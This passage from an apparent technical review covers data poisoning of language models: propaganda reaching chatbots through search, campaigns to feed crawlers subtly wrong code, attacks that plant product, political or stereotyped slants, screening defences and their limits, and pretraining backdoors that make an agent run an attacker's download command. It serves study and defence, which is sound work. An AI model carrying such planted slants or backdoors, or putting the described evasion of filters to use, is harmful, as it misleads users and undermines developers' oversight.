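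The audits selected their questions differently and counted different things, so the difference between 33% and under 10% does not show a decline. Questions about fifteen stories chosen because the network had spread them test the worst case. Greene and Shapiro attribute earlier, more alarming results mainly to the small scale of that work. Their own figures better indicate what a user asking about Ukraine is likely to see.

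Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so these rates don't show that the propaganda changed any model's weights. A link to a Pravda site suggests that the search found the page. Demos describes a case in which a model from the French company Mistral supported a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency mining, citing an article by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Demos calls the underlying tactic "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical term for answering with the help of a search.

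Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had groomed the models, its influence would appear in answers to both general and specific questions. In their audit, references to Pravda sites clustered around narrow questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. They attribute this to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, also discusses data voids, but says hostile states may be targeting them deliberately.

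Poisoned training data, like retrieval, would affect narrow questions most, because there is little competing text on those subjects. The clustering is therefore weaker evidence against altered weights than it seems. The links are better evidence for retrieval, but the same sites may also have influenced training.

Simple experiments could show whether a model learned a false story in training or received it through web search or the prompt. An auditor could ask the same questions with web search switched off, or compare versions of the model whose training data ended before and after the story appeared. If a model repeats a story first published after its training data ended, the story must have come from the search or the prompt. For an open model, researchers could also retrain a small version without the suspect sites. Published rates of repetition and citation cannot replace these tests.

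### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Some opponents of AI want to damage models by feeding bad text to the crawlers that collect training data. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to direct crawlers to pages of code with subtle errors. A website owner can see from server logs that a crawler downloaded such a page, but the download is not evidence that a developer trained on it or that any model became worse.

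The pages would still have to pass the developer's filters. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, rewriting removed the effect of gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language. Plausible falsehoods are therefore more likely to get through than obvious junk. The researchers did not test faulty code, which a developer could also screen by running it.

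A campaign to make models worse at everything would need an enormous number of pages, because a few thousand would be a tiny fraction of a modern training corpus. A few thousand pages could do more if they all repeated one error about a little-used programming library, because they might outnumber the correct examples. To show that this had happened, someone would need to find the error in a model without web access, and find it less often in a comparable model trained without those pages.

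## What poisoning does to bias

Bias here means a systematic slant in a model's outputs towards or against a person, group, product or view. An answer can be slanted even if every statement in it is true, for example if it lists a politician's failures and leaves out the successes. A test of factual accuracy may therefore not detect the slant.

### Measuring a slant

The simplest measure is the rate of mention, the share of answers that name a particular product or person. It works well for hidden advertising, where the attacker wants the mention itself, but it doesn't show whether the answer was favourable. For that, researchers score the sentiment of each answer, usually with a classifier or another language model. Any slant in the scoring model carries over to the scores.

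Both measures need a comparison, because one airline may simply be better than another. In a paired-prompt test, the tester asks the same question twice and changes only the name. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model, once about airline A and once about airline B. Both answers are favourable for 55 questions, only A's for 30, only B's for 10, and neither for 5. Airline A therefore gets favourable answers 85% of the time and B 65%:

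gap = (30 − 10) / 100 = 20 percentage points

standard error = √(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)²/100) / 100 = 6 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 8 to 32 points, so the model favours A. But a clean version of the same model might favour A too. Suppose the clean model gives a favourable answer for A alone on 18 questions and for B alone on 10. Its gap is then 8 points, which is 12 points smaller than the poisoned model's. The standard error of that difference is about 8 points if the two models' results are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 4 points and the effect of poisoning would be fairly clear.

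Graf and colleagues used such pairs when they swapped Citroën and Renault, though they compared probabilities instead of written answers. Written answers can also be slanted in ways that a sentiment score may miss. For example, a model may write less about one side of a dispute, or refuse to do something for one group that it does for another.

### Early attacks on opinions

Wan and colleagues poisoned models to classify negative texts about James Bond as positive. In 2023 they also reported that about 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks that were not in its training data. A company that used such a model to sort customer reviews might see one product's ratings fall for no apparent reason.

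Later that year, Yan and colleagues introduced virtual prompt injection, which makes a model answer questions about a chosen subject as if every user had added the attacker's instruction. Fifty-two poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the fine-tuning set, raised the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%.

Bowen and colleagues also included political bias among the three kinds of poisoning they tested in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). From experiments on 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, they concluded that larger models are easier to poison.

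### A slant confined to one task

The attacks in *PoisonForge* tie the slant to a kind of task instead of a subject. A poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever it writes a poem, whatever the poem is about, and behave normally when it translates or answers questions. A tester cannot search for a trigger word, because there isn't one. The audit for such attacks in *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) therefore looks for the affected task first.

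The 12 models had 2 to 32 billion weights and came from five families. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from one further task, which was writing a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, or a story from a short summary of an event. They chose creative tasks because unrelated content doesn't look odd in them.

The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. The fixed version always used the same item, such as "1997" or "Guatemala", while the category version could use any member of a group, such as any country in Central America. A mention of Guatemala is neither praise nor criticism, so these experiments measure hidden placement rather than opinion. An attacker who wanted to advertise a brand would seek similar placement.

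The average success rate on the poem task was 38.8%, but rates varied widely. Mistral-7B averaged 25.9% over its 16 settings and Qwen-2-14B averaged 52.2%, while the best single attack, which made Qwen-3-8B mention years, reached 91.5%. Some of these successes may not be due to the poison, because the baseline checks covered only unrelated tasks and clean models presumably also write poems about birds, the fixed animal keyword.

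The planted content rarely appeared in unrelated tasks. On 500 prompts from 50 such tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, compared with none before fine-tuning. Two models averaged about 1.3% to 1.4%, and one attack reached 6.6%, which a careful tester might notice. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point. The largest change, 3.4 points, was a gain, and nearly half of the scores rose, so the changes look more like chance than damage. But these tests covered only one type of attack, with "1997" as the planted content.

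The attacker's choices and the developer's both had large effects:

| Choice | Lower success | Higher success |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions per poisoned example, fixed content | One: 26.0% | Five: 57.7% |
| Mentions per poisoned example, category | One: 21.1% | Five: 50.4% |
| Length of answer | About 1,000 words: 11.4% | 100 words: 33.7% |
| Task | Story from facts: 12.3% | Poem from a title: 38.8% |
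| Weights trained | All: 4.7% | Adapter only: 43.1% |
| Text used for the loss | Prompt and response: 17.7% | Response only: 38.6% |

The last two rows cover the developer's choices, and each comes from three models. The researchers think that full training spreads the poison's effect across too many weights. But they used a learning rate ten times lower for full training than for adapters, so the comparison has the same weakness that Feng and colleagues criticised in work on subliminal learning. Computing the loss on prompts as well as responses halved the success rate. Developers could do this to resist poisoning, but Furukawa and Oprea found that it made models leak more of their training questions.

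*PoisonForge* attributes the effect of length to dilution, since one mention makes up a smaller part of a longer answer. In a follow-up with Qwen-2-7B, the success rate for years at 1,000 words rose from 13.2% to 45.6% when every poisoned answer had its mention near the beginning, and to 32.2% when the mention always came near the end. A consistent position may therefore also matter.

The type of content mattered most when the model had to learn a category. With five mentions per example, success was 77.9% for years but 12.7% for male pop singers. The ten poisoned examples about years contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, because they had learned to insert any year. With singers, they mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. A filter that searched a poisoned model's answers for the exact years in its poisoned training data would have missed most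 of the years the model inserted.

Model size was the weakest predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.06 across 864 settings. This seems to contradict Bowen and colleagues, although the two largest models had the highest average success on the poem task. Both belong to the Qwen family, so the effects of size and family are hard to separate.

The researchers also tried to forecast an attack's success without training the language model. They used a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to classify each attack's success rate as low (under 20%), medium or high (over 50%) from five features such as model size and answer length. On the poem task, the forecast was right 71.2% of the time for language models that were not in its training data. On the two story tasks, it was right only 47.9% and 37.8% of the time, because it predicted success rates as high as those for poems.

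Adding the average length of a task's prompts raised these figures to 74.7% and 82.6%. But the three tasks give this feature only three values (3, 35 and 56 words), so it does little more than identify the task. A fourth task, writing dialogue, does not fit the pattern. Its prompts averaged 126 words, yet attacks on it succeeded more often than attacks on the task with 56-word prompts. A developer could use such a forecast to rank the risks within a familiar task, but would still need to train and test a model to assess a new task.

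### Bias that grows in distillation

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who controls some of the contractors writing a teacher model's fine-tuning examples. The attacker does not know the design of the teacher or of the student model later trained on its outputs, and takes no part in the distillation.

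In one example, a customer complains that a drinking glass broke and cut their feet. When asked to summarise the review, the student model reports the fault correctly, then recommends an invented shop called Gibble. The six kinds of bias tested also included links to phishing sites, manipulated narratives and insecure code.

When the attack targeted one task, the teacher gave biased responses 69.4% of the time after fine-tuning on a set with 25 poisoned examples (0.25% of the set). The student did so 76.9% of the time. When the attacker aimed to spread the bias to all tasks, it appeared about 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks that the training had not covered. How serious these increases are depends on how common the bias was in the teacher. A 29-fold increase could be from 0.1% to 2.9% or from 3% to 87%.

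Under the mixture argument, a student should copy the teacher's rate of bias, not exceed it. The increase may occur because the student trains on far more biased examples than the teacher did. If a developer collects 1,000 summaries from a teacher that slants 69.4% of them, the student trains on about 694 biased summaries, whereas the teacher trained on 25 poisoned examples. The student may therefore learn the bias more thoroughly and apply it more widely. A developer who tested only the teacher on unrelated tasks could easily underestimate the student's bias.

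Filtering out the obviously slanted responses may not be enough. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes work by Conmy in which political censorship passed from one model to another through distillation. Such traits could still pass to the student after the researchers had removed the documents that plainly showed them. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text also transferred favourable sentiment towards Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between model families. Number lists rarely transferred preferences between families.

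### Demographic stereotypes

Most poisoning research on bias concerns politicians and brands. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead used a form of subliminal learning to strengthen stereotypes about religion, race, gender and poverty. They weakened a teacher model's safety training and gave it a prompt that presented a stereotype as fact. The teacher then wrote creative pieces or code, and filters removed anything that referred to the stereotyped group, even indirectly. Student models based on the same model as the teacher trained on what was left, including up to 3,700 creative pieces for each stereotype.

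The researchers measured the result with BBQ, a test whose questions describe a situation and ask, for example, which of two people committed a crime. In the questions they used, the description does not contain the answer, so the only correct response is "unknown". The score is

bias score = β × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers. In BBQ's usual definition, β runs from −1, when every other answer contradicts the stereotype, to 1, when every other answer follows it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60 unknowns, 30 stereotyped choices and 10 opposite ones. Then β is (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5, and the score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20.

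Training on the creative pieces raised the score for every stereotype in all three main models:

| Stereotype | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | +46.3 | +35.4 | +26.8 |
| Poor people as lazy | +21.9 | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| Black people as athletic | +16.6 | +14.5 | +8.9 |
| Men as leaders | +16.0 | +20.6 | +22.3 |

These are the highest scores reached at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate what a developer who stopped at a fixed point would see. Code had a weaker effect, with an average rise of 7.9 points, and mathematics had almost none. The researchers suggest that a mathematical solution leaves little room for anything else.

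The effect again depended on the match between teacher and student. Mistral's average score rose by 19.3 points after training on data from its own family, but by only 6.6 points after training on data from Llama. OLMo's score fell by 2.7 points after training on data from Llama. A company that downloads a synthetic dataset of unknown origin would therefore usually face a weaker attack than the table suggests.

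The bias also appeared in free writing. The share of Llama students' answers that GPT-4o classified as biased rose by 26 percentage points for religion, 50 for race and 62 for poverty. GPT-4o also classified about a fifth of the original model's answers as biased, so the increases are more informative than the totals.

Cho and colleagues also conclude that the attack barely affects general ability, but their figures do not support this. They report changes such as −0.12 on a science test, −0.09 on school mathematics and −0.04 on programming, and label them percentage points. The mathematics test, GSM8K, has 1,319 questions, so one question changes the score by about 0.08 points. Some reported changes, such as −0.03 on that test, are smaller than this, which is impossible unless they are averages over several runs. If the numbers are fractions instead, Llama lost 12 points in science and 9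 in mathematics, and the developer could have clearly seen the damage on an ordinary benchmark.

### Political views from harmless-seeming data

A model's politics can also shift when its training examples seem harmless. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) calls this ideological generalisation and measures it in two ways. Breadth is how far the shift extends to topics absent from the training data. Amplification is how much stronger the shift is after fine-tuning than after few-shot prompting, which puts some of the same examples in the prompt.

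Few-shot prompting shifted the models in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less strongly. Some fine-tuned models endorsed political violence or a link between race and IQ, though their training examples were about very different subjects. Fine-tuning also made models agree more readily with users who held false beliefs about health. The effect also occurred in Google's Gemma-3, and it persisted when the researchers mixed in generic data. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed within one percentage point of the original.

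These results resemble the experiment in which old bird names gave a model a 19th-century persona. The comparison with prompting suggests that a developer could check the data cheaply before paying for a fine-tuning run, by putting a sample of the examples in a prompt and asking the model some political questions. Because fine-tuning has a larger effect than prompting, even a small shift in the answers would be a reason for more testing, and no visible shift would not prove the data safe.

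### Planted slant and ordinary slant

Ordinary training data is politically slanted even without poisoning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the data behind OLMo 2, an open model, and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The models' positions on policy questions tended to match the prevailing view in the data. A left- or right-leaning result on a political test is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

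Cho and colleagues examined whether their data had introduced the stereotypes or only brought out ones the models had learned in pretraining. They argue that the data introduced them, partly because the effect was so specific. At one point in training, Llama's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7 points while the average for other religions had fallen by 3.0. But the teacher's prompt had singled out Muslims, and training could bring out an existing stereotype about one group just as selectively.

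In a second test, poisoning with reversed stereotypes, such as the idea that Black people are academic, raised the share of answers showing the intended slant by only 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, compared with 26.4 to 61.6 for familiar stereotypes. The researchers take the small rise as evidence that data can plant a new slant. But the size of the difference suggests instead that pretraining largely determined how far the attacker could strengthen a chosen stereotype.

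Their control experiments give better evidence that the poisoned data caused the increase. Creative pieces from an ordinary teacher with no stereotype in its prompt changed Llama's average bias score by 0.9 points. Pieces from the weakened teacher, also without a stereotype, raised it by 4.7, and the full attack, which combined the weakened teacher with a stereotype prompt, raised it by 21.6. The researchers credit the stereotype prompt with about 78% of the total, which assumes that the effects of the prompt and the weakened teacher add up. But an ordinary teacher, apparently given the same prompt, produced data that lowered the score by 3.4 points, so the prompt raised bias only in combination with the weakened teacher.

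A developer can run the same kind of control by training a matched model without the suspect data and subtracting its gap on paired prompts from the original model's gap, as in the airline example. The result shows whether the data caused the slant but not whether anyone intended it, since a one-sided collection of honest opinions could have the same effect. Evidence of intent has to come from the data's origin, such as who published it, when it appeared and how many copies share the same wording.

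Researchers have such evidence of origin for the Pravda network, but its effect on models is uncertain. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, expects this to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. It bases this prediction on a count of crawled pages, but developers discard most crawled pages. If Dolma 3's filters kept 5.5% of these articles, as they did of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues tested, about 2,200 would remain. Those would most affect models' answers about stories that only the network had reported.

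## Screening data before training

Researchers have identified the Pravda network's sites, so a developer can remove its articles from a crawl by web address. Most poisoned data can't be identified this way. The table lists the main checks in the order developers usually apply them.

| Check | What it examines | Signal | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and contributor limits | Accounts | Who sent the data, and how much | Less data from honest contributors | Attackers with many accounts; text from the open web |
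| Provenance records | The history of each item | Unknown source, or a change since the original | Record-keeping; loss of data without a history | Poison from a trusted source |
| Deduplication | The whole collection | Identical or nearly identical text | Computation; loss of honest repetition | Poison with new wording each time |
| Anomaly and content filters | One item at a time | Odd wording or format | Loss of clean items | Fluent falsehoods |
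| Model-based review | One item at a time | A model's judgment of the content | A model call for every item | Faults the model overlooks; effects the text does not show |
| Training with and without a source | A whole source | A difference in behaviour | At least one extra training run per source | Behaviour nobody tests for |

### Limits on contributors

Some known attacks on deployed systems relied on volume. For example, NIST describes attackers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Capping the number of examples accepted from each account makes such attacks more laborious. The standard attack by Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned votes, so a cap of 10 votes per account would force the attacker to use 20 accounts. Checking a phone number or payment card makes each extra account more expensive, but it also puts off some honest users, and a verified person can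 still be dishonest. Hillel and colleagues tested no defence, so nobody knows how well a cap would work against their attack.

Limiting each contributor's weight helps most when other people vote on the same subject. Suppose one account casts 60 votes for a false answer and 40 other accounts each cast one vote against it. If the company counts at most 5 votes per account, the attacker's share falls from 60% to 5/45, or 11%. By the earlier formula for DPO with β = 0.1, a false answer that starts at 1% probability would fall to almost zero instead of rising to 37%. If nobody else votes on the subject, the attacker still has 100% of the votes. A company could wait until several independent accounts have rated a subject before training on it, but this would ignore honest feedback on rare subjects, where models most need correction.

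Caps on how many judgments each person contributes do not stop a dishonest organiser from skewing the data. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied a case in which everyone answers truthfully and keeps the same workload, but the organiser uses past answers to decide who judges what. They simulated this with recorded judgments by 104 people on whether a chatbot's responses were safe. Each person judged three responses, and the gender balance for each response stayed fixed. In one split of the data, a model trained on judgments from the steered assignments flagged new responses as unsafe 63 percentage points more often than models trained on assignments that ignored past answers. In another split, the difference was 5 points.

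In a second task, people rated hazards in road videos, and steering moved the model's average score up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Assigning some of the videos by a fixed rule that ignored past ratings narrowed the gap between the two steered models without reducing anyone's participation. An auditor of feedback data would therefore need a record of who judged which items, as well as how many votes each person cast.

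### Records of origin

A provenance record lists where an item came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. Developers often add a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint. A matching hash shows that a dataset is the one its publisher released, but it does not protect against poisoned data that was already in the publisher's version.

Records of origin work best when the developer knows which sources to avoid. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain and of crawler tarpits, which trap web crawlers in endless generated pages. Using Reddit posts, they found eight public addresses that served such material. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents of the tools' output from three of these addresses in the first half of 2026. A developer could remove all of these documents by address, however convincing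 the text.

But a blocklist built from those posts would have missed most of the material. The posts did not include two sites run by the developer of one tarpit. Those sites supplied another 4,353 documents, or 88.5% of all the tool output the researchers found in the archive. Website owners can also serve Poison Fountain's text from their own addresses.

Zhang and colleagues found a tarpit page among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a finished public training corpus built from Common Crawl. They did not train a model on any of the material, so its presence is not evidence of harm.

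### Removing duplicates

Deduplication programs compare documents and keep one copy of any that are identical or nearly identical. This stops an attacker from multiplying a page simply by copying it. A blogger's home-made tarpit reused a small pool of pages, and its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. But Poison Fountain generates a new response to every request, and all 14 of its captures were different. Because its text keeps changing, fingerprints of known poison can't be used to find the rest either.

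Removing duplicates can help an attacker. In the museum example, the false year had a probability of 20% because there were 1,000 clean documents and 250 false ones. If most of the clean documents were copies of one press release, deduplication might leave only 50 of them. If the attacker had worded all 250 false documents differently, they would all remain, and the probability of the false year would rise to 83%.

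### What text filters catch

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the filters that developers apply to crawled pages remove deliberate errors. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of the sample.

For code, the researchers used the filters behind StarCoder2, an open code model. These kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Errors were almost as common after filtering (65.2%) as before (66.5%). The test assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's training data came from such repositories.

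For text, they used the filters behind three public corpora:

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filters removed real documentation and ordinary web pages almost as completely as poisoned text, so their high removal rate does not show that they can detect poison. Most of the Poison Fountain text they rejected failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and real documentation failed that rule even more often. The filters reacted to the format of the text, and errors made no difference. Format mattered just as much for tarpit pages, where changing one small layout detail raised the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

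Data from three published attacks, including the backdoor by Rando and Tramèr, also passed the public filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the matching clean data. Commercial developers' private filters may do better.

Perplexity filters flag text that a language model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested one that wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.80% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in another. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text, so the filter mostly flagged clean examples. Poison Fountain's text was also more predictable than FineWeb's, with a median perplexity of 31 against 42.

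Filters can catch undisguised poison. A standard quality classifier from NVIDIA marked every poisoned item in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, but those items were not disguised. The best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tested had an F1 score of only 0.378 against poisoned examples that read like normal course material.

### The base-rate problem

Even a much better filter has difficulty when poison is rare. Suppose that 250 of 10 million items are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

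poisoned items flagged = 0.90 × 250 = 225

clean items flagged = 0.01 × 9,999,750 ≈ 100,000

Only about one in 445 flagged items is poisoned, and a person reading one item per minute would need about 1,670 hours to check them all. For half of the flagged items to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 44,000 clean items. Real filters wrongly flag far more. *TraceGuard* reports that its filter for image-caption pairs removed 5.00% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 500,000 items in a dataset of 10 million.

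Fine-tuning files are far easier to check. If 250 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the same filter would flag 225 of them and about 98 clean ones. Someone could read all the flagged examples in an afternoon.

A developer with a large corpus can delete everything the filter flags, without working out which items are poisoned. In the example, this removes 1% of the clean data and leaves 25 of the 250 poisoned items, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. For the museum with 50 clean documents, it would cut the probability of the false year from 83% to about 34%. When everything flagged is deleted, the catch rate matters more than the number of false alarms, and a filter that caught 2.8% of the poisoned items would leave 243. Deletion does more harm than the 1% figure suggests if the lost items are mostly of one kind, as with the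 technical documentation that FineWeb's filters removed.

### Review by language models

A language model can check training data for false statements and faulty logic, which format rules do not cover. This takes a model call for every item, so it is more practical for a fine-tuning file than for a corpus of billions of pages. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators and measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the annotators, so models at the lower end would add little to screening.

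Small classifiers take less compute, but those in common use score pages on apparent quality. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Poison Fountain's text reads like technical documentation, which may explain the high scores.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the content by running code and verifying imported functions and stated facts. The medical knowledge-graph check similarly verifies a model's answers. Each check covers only one kind of fault. For example, a check for nonexistent imports would have flagged ordinary code more often than Poison Fountain's code (10.0% versus 3.0%).

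A perfect fact-checker would pass a dataset in which every entry is true or, like a list of numbers, makes no claim. Ye and colleagues found that reading such data also reveals little about its effect. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) reported that stress tests at Anthropic found harmful training sets that passed screening.

### Defences for preference data

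Votes and comparisons contain little text to inspect, because the poison may be nothing more than a false label on an ordinary response. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore do not try to find false labels. They limit the damage that any label could do. In the simplified form of DPO described earlier, the developer can calculate before training how far reversing a pair's label would shift the gradient:

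impact = β ‖ψ(preferred response) − ψ(rejected response)‖

Here ψ is the list of features that the model uses to score a response, and the bars give the length of the difference. A pair of similar responses has a small impact, since it hardly matters which one wins. The impact is the same whichever response the label favours, so an attacker cannot disguise a pair by flipping its label. The developer estimates the maximum number of false labels, K, and drops the K pairs with the highest impact. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

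The researchers reversed 48,000 of the 160,000 labels in a public dataset, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model trained on the altered labels and one trained on clean labels. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the highest impact, dropping pairs cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This result is close to the best case for the defence, because it ranked pairs by the same score as the attack and used the same K. Against an attack that steered the model toward a chosen target, dropping pairs lowered the divergence by 9.3%, and giving them less weight lowered it by 4.9%. Both reductions are relative to a model that used all the pairs and had the same penalty on large weight changes.

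Yang and colleagues describe the 30% attack as a severe stress test. At lower rates, losing clean data can do more harm than the attack. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets K too low. Almost all the tests used the simplified model, so the benefit for full language models is uncertain. The method also ignores who supplied each pair, so it cannot use a cluster of suspicious votes from one account as evidence.

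*SAFER* (2025) lists other filters for preference data, which use simple rules or the combined judgment of several models. It also cites an attack that reversed 0.3% of the labels and got past conventional defences.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can avoid preference labels by scoring the model's answers with a fixed rule, such as one that checks a mathematical result. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no outside labels to falsify. However, an attacker could still poison the earlier fine-tuning data, and a customer who writes the scoring rule, as on Amazon's service, could write a harmful one.

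### Training with and without a source

Before accepting a source, a developer can train matched models with and without it, as in the controls described earlier. According to NIST, an early method of this kind, called RONI, tests single examples and excludes any that lower the model's accuracy. Accuracy testing works for poison that makes a model worse in general, but to detect a backdoor or a single false claim, the developer has to compare the two models' answers on the subjects most at risk.

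Leaving out each of 20 sources in turn is expensive because it takes 21 training runs. Pallakonda and colleagues found that chance alone can decide whether a model learns a backdoor, so one run per source may not be enough. A small model is cheaper to train but may not learn the same backdoor as the full-sized one. An attacker can also spread poison over several sources. If the 250 false documents about the museum came equally from two websites, removing one website would lower the probability of the false year only from 83% to 71%.

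NIST describes defences that guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoning by dividing the training set into separate parts, training a model on each part and combining the models' outputs by vote. Each poisoned example can affect only the model trained on it, so 250 poisoned examples can change at most 250 votes. Even if all the models would otherwise agree, guaranteeing the result against 250 changed votes would require at least 501 models, which is impractical for large language models.

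### Why judging examples singly has a limit

Filters and reviewers usually score each item separately, but an item's effect depends on what else is in the training set. The museum's false opening year and the accurately labelled reviews in a clean-label attack both rely on many similar items appearing in the training set, which a score for a single item cannot reflect.

A developer could search the whole collection for suspicious patterns, such as names that nearly always appear with one label. But clean data also contains such patterns. For example, a popular film's name may appear almost entirely with positive labels. NIST cites a result showing that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data without some assumption about the attack.

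Training a model on one source alone can also miss poisoned data, because Clarke and colleagues found examples that had almost no effect by themselves but created a backdoor when combined with matching clean data. A better test is to compare models trained on the full mixture with and without the source, provided that the test prompts include the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also suggest standardising the tags and templates that identify a source before mixing datasets, so that these cannot serve as triggers, but they have not tested this.

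Data screening also does not protect against a base model that was poisoned before the developer downloaded it. In tests by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks made during another.

### Official guidance and law

NIST's taxonomy, which has no legal force, recommends access controls, data sanitisation and records of provenance and integrity. It also advises publishers of web datasets to release hashes, and downloaders to check them. It notes that poison in a large corpus may be very difficult to detect and that sanitisation works less well against stealthy attacks. It therefore recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage from bad outputs.

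In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It recommends a signed log of data changes whose existing entries cannot be altered, hashes for stored and transmitted data, and a digital signature from anyone who revises a dataset. It also advises organisations to check data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to protect user feedback to the same standard as other training data.

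The NSA guidance also encourages organisations to have suppliers formally certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, because a supplier that has failed to detect poisoned data can still sign it honestly.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. It does not prescribe a method or an acceptable error rate. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one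 is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot does not normally count as high-risk unless its provider intends it for such a use.

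## Finding and removing poison after training

Every filter misses some poison, and a company that downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data. The company can try to find and remove the poison in the trained model, or hope that later training on clean data has already removed it.

### Whether clean training removes poison

Most models go through several stages of clean training after pretraining, so poison from the web matters only if it survives them. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this by pretraining models from scratch. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for models with 600 million to 7 billion weights, then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: making the model produce gibberish or repeat the user's prompt after a trigger, and making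 it favor a chosen product or false fact without any trigger. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

The failed attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. After clean training, the trigger often made the models' answers incoherent, but a safety classifier did not rate them consistently more harmful than a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models had too little training to learn such a complex behaviour.

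In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed that a harmful action can also survive clean training. After all the training described earlier, a request containing a certain kind of file path could still make a poisoned agent respond with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The pretraining data had included about 500,000 poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the tokens.

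The paper's abstract gives a success rate of roughly 92% for the largest model without explaining that this is a pass@32 rate, for which one malicious command in 32 responses is enough. The rates for single responses are much lower:

| Weights | Prompts with a malicious command in 32 responses | Single responses with a malicious command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
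| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The first measure applies when an attacker gets many attempts, while the second is closer to the risk in a single request. Even the lower figure is about one in two for the largest model.

With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model gave the command in 1.8% of single responses, and at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely to work, about 40% of them would have produced the command within 32 attempts. The successes must therefore have come from relatively few prompts, so a tester would learn more from trying many different prompts than from repeating a few.

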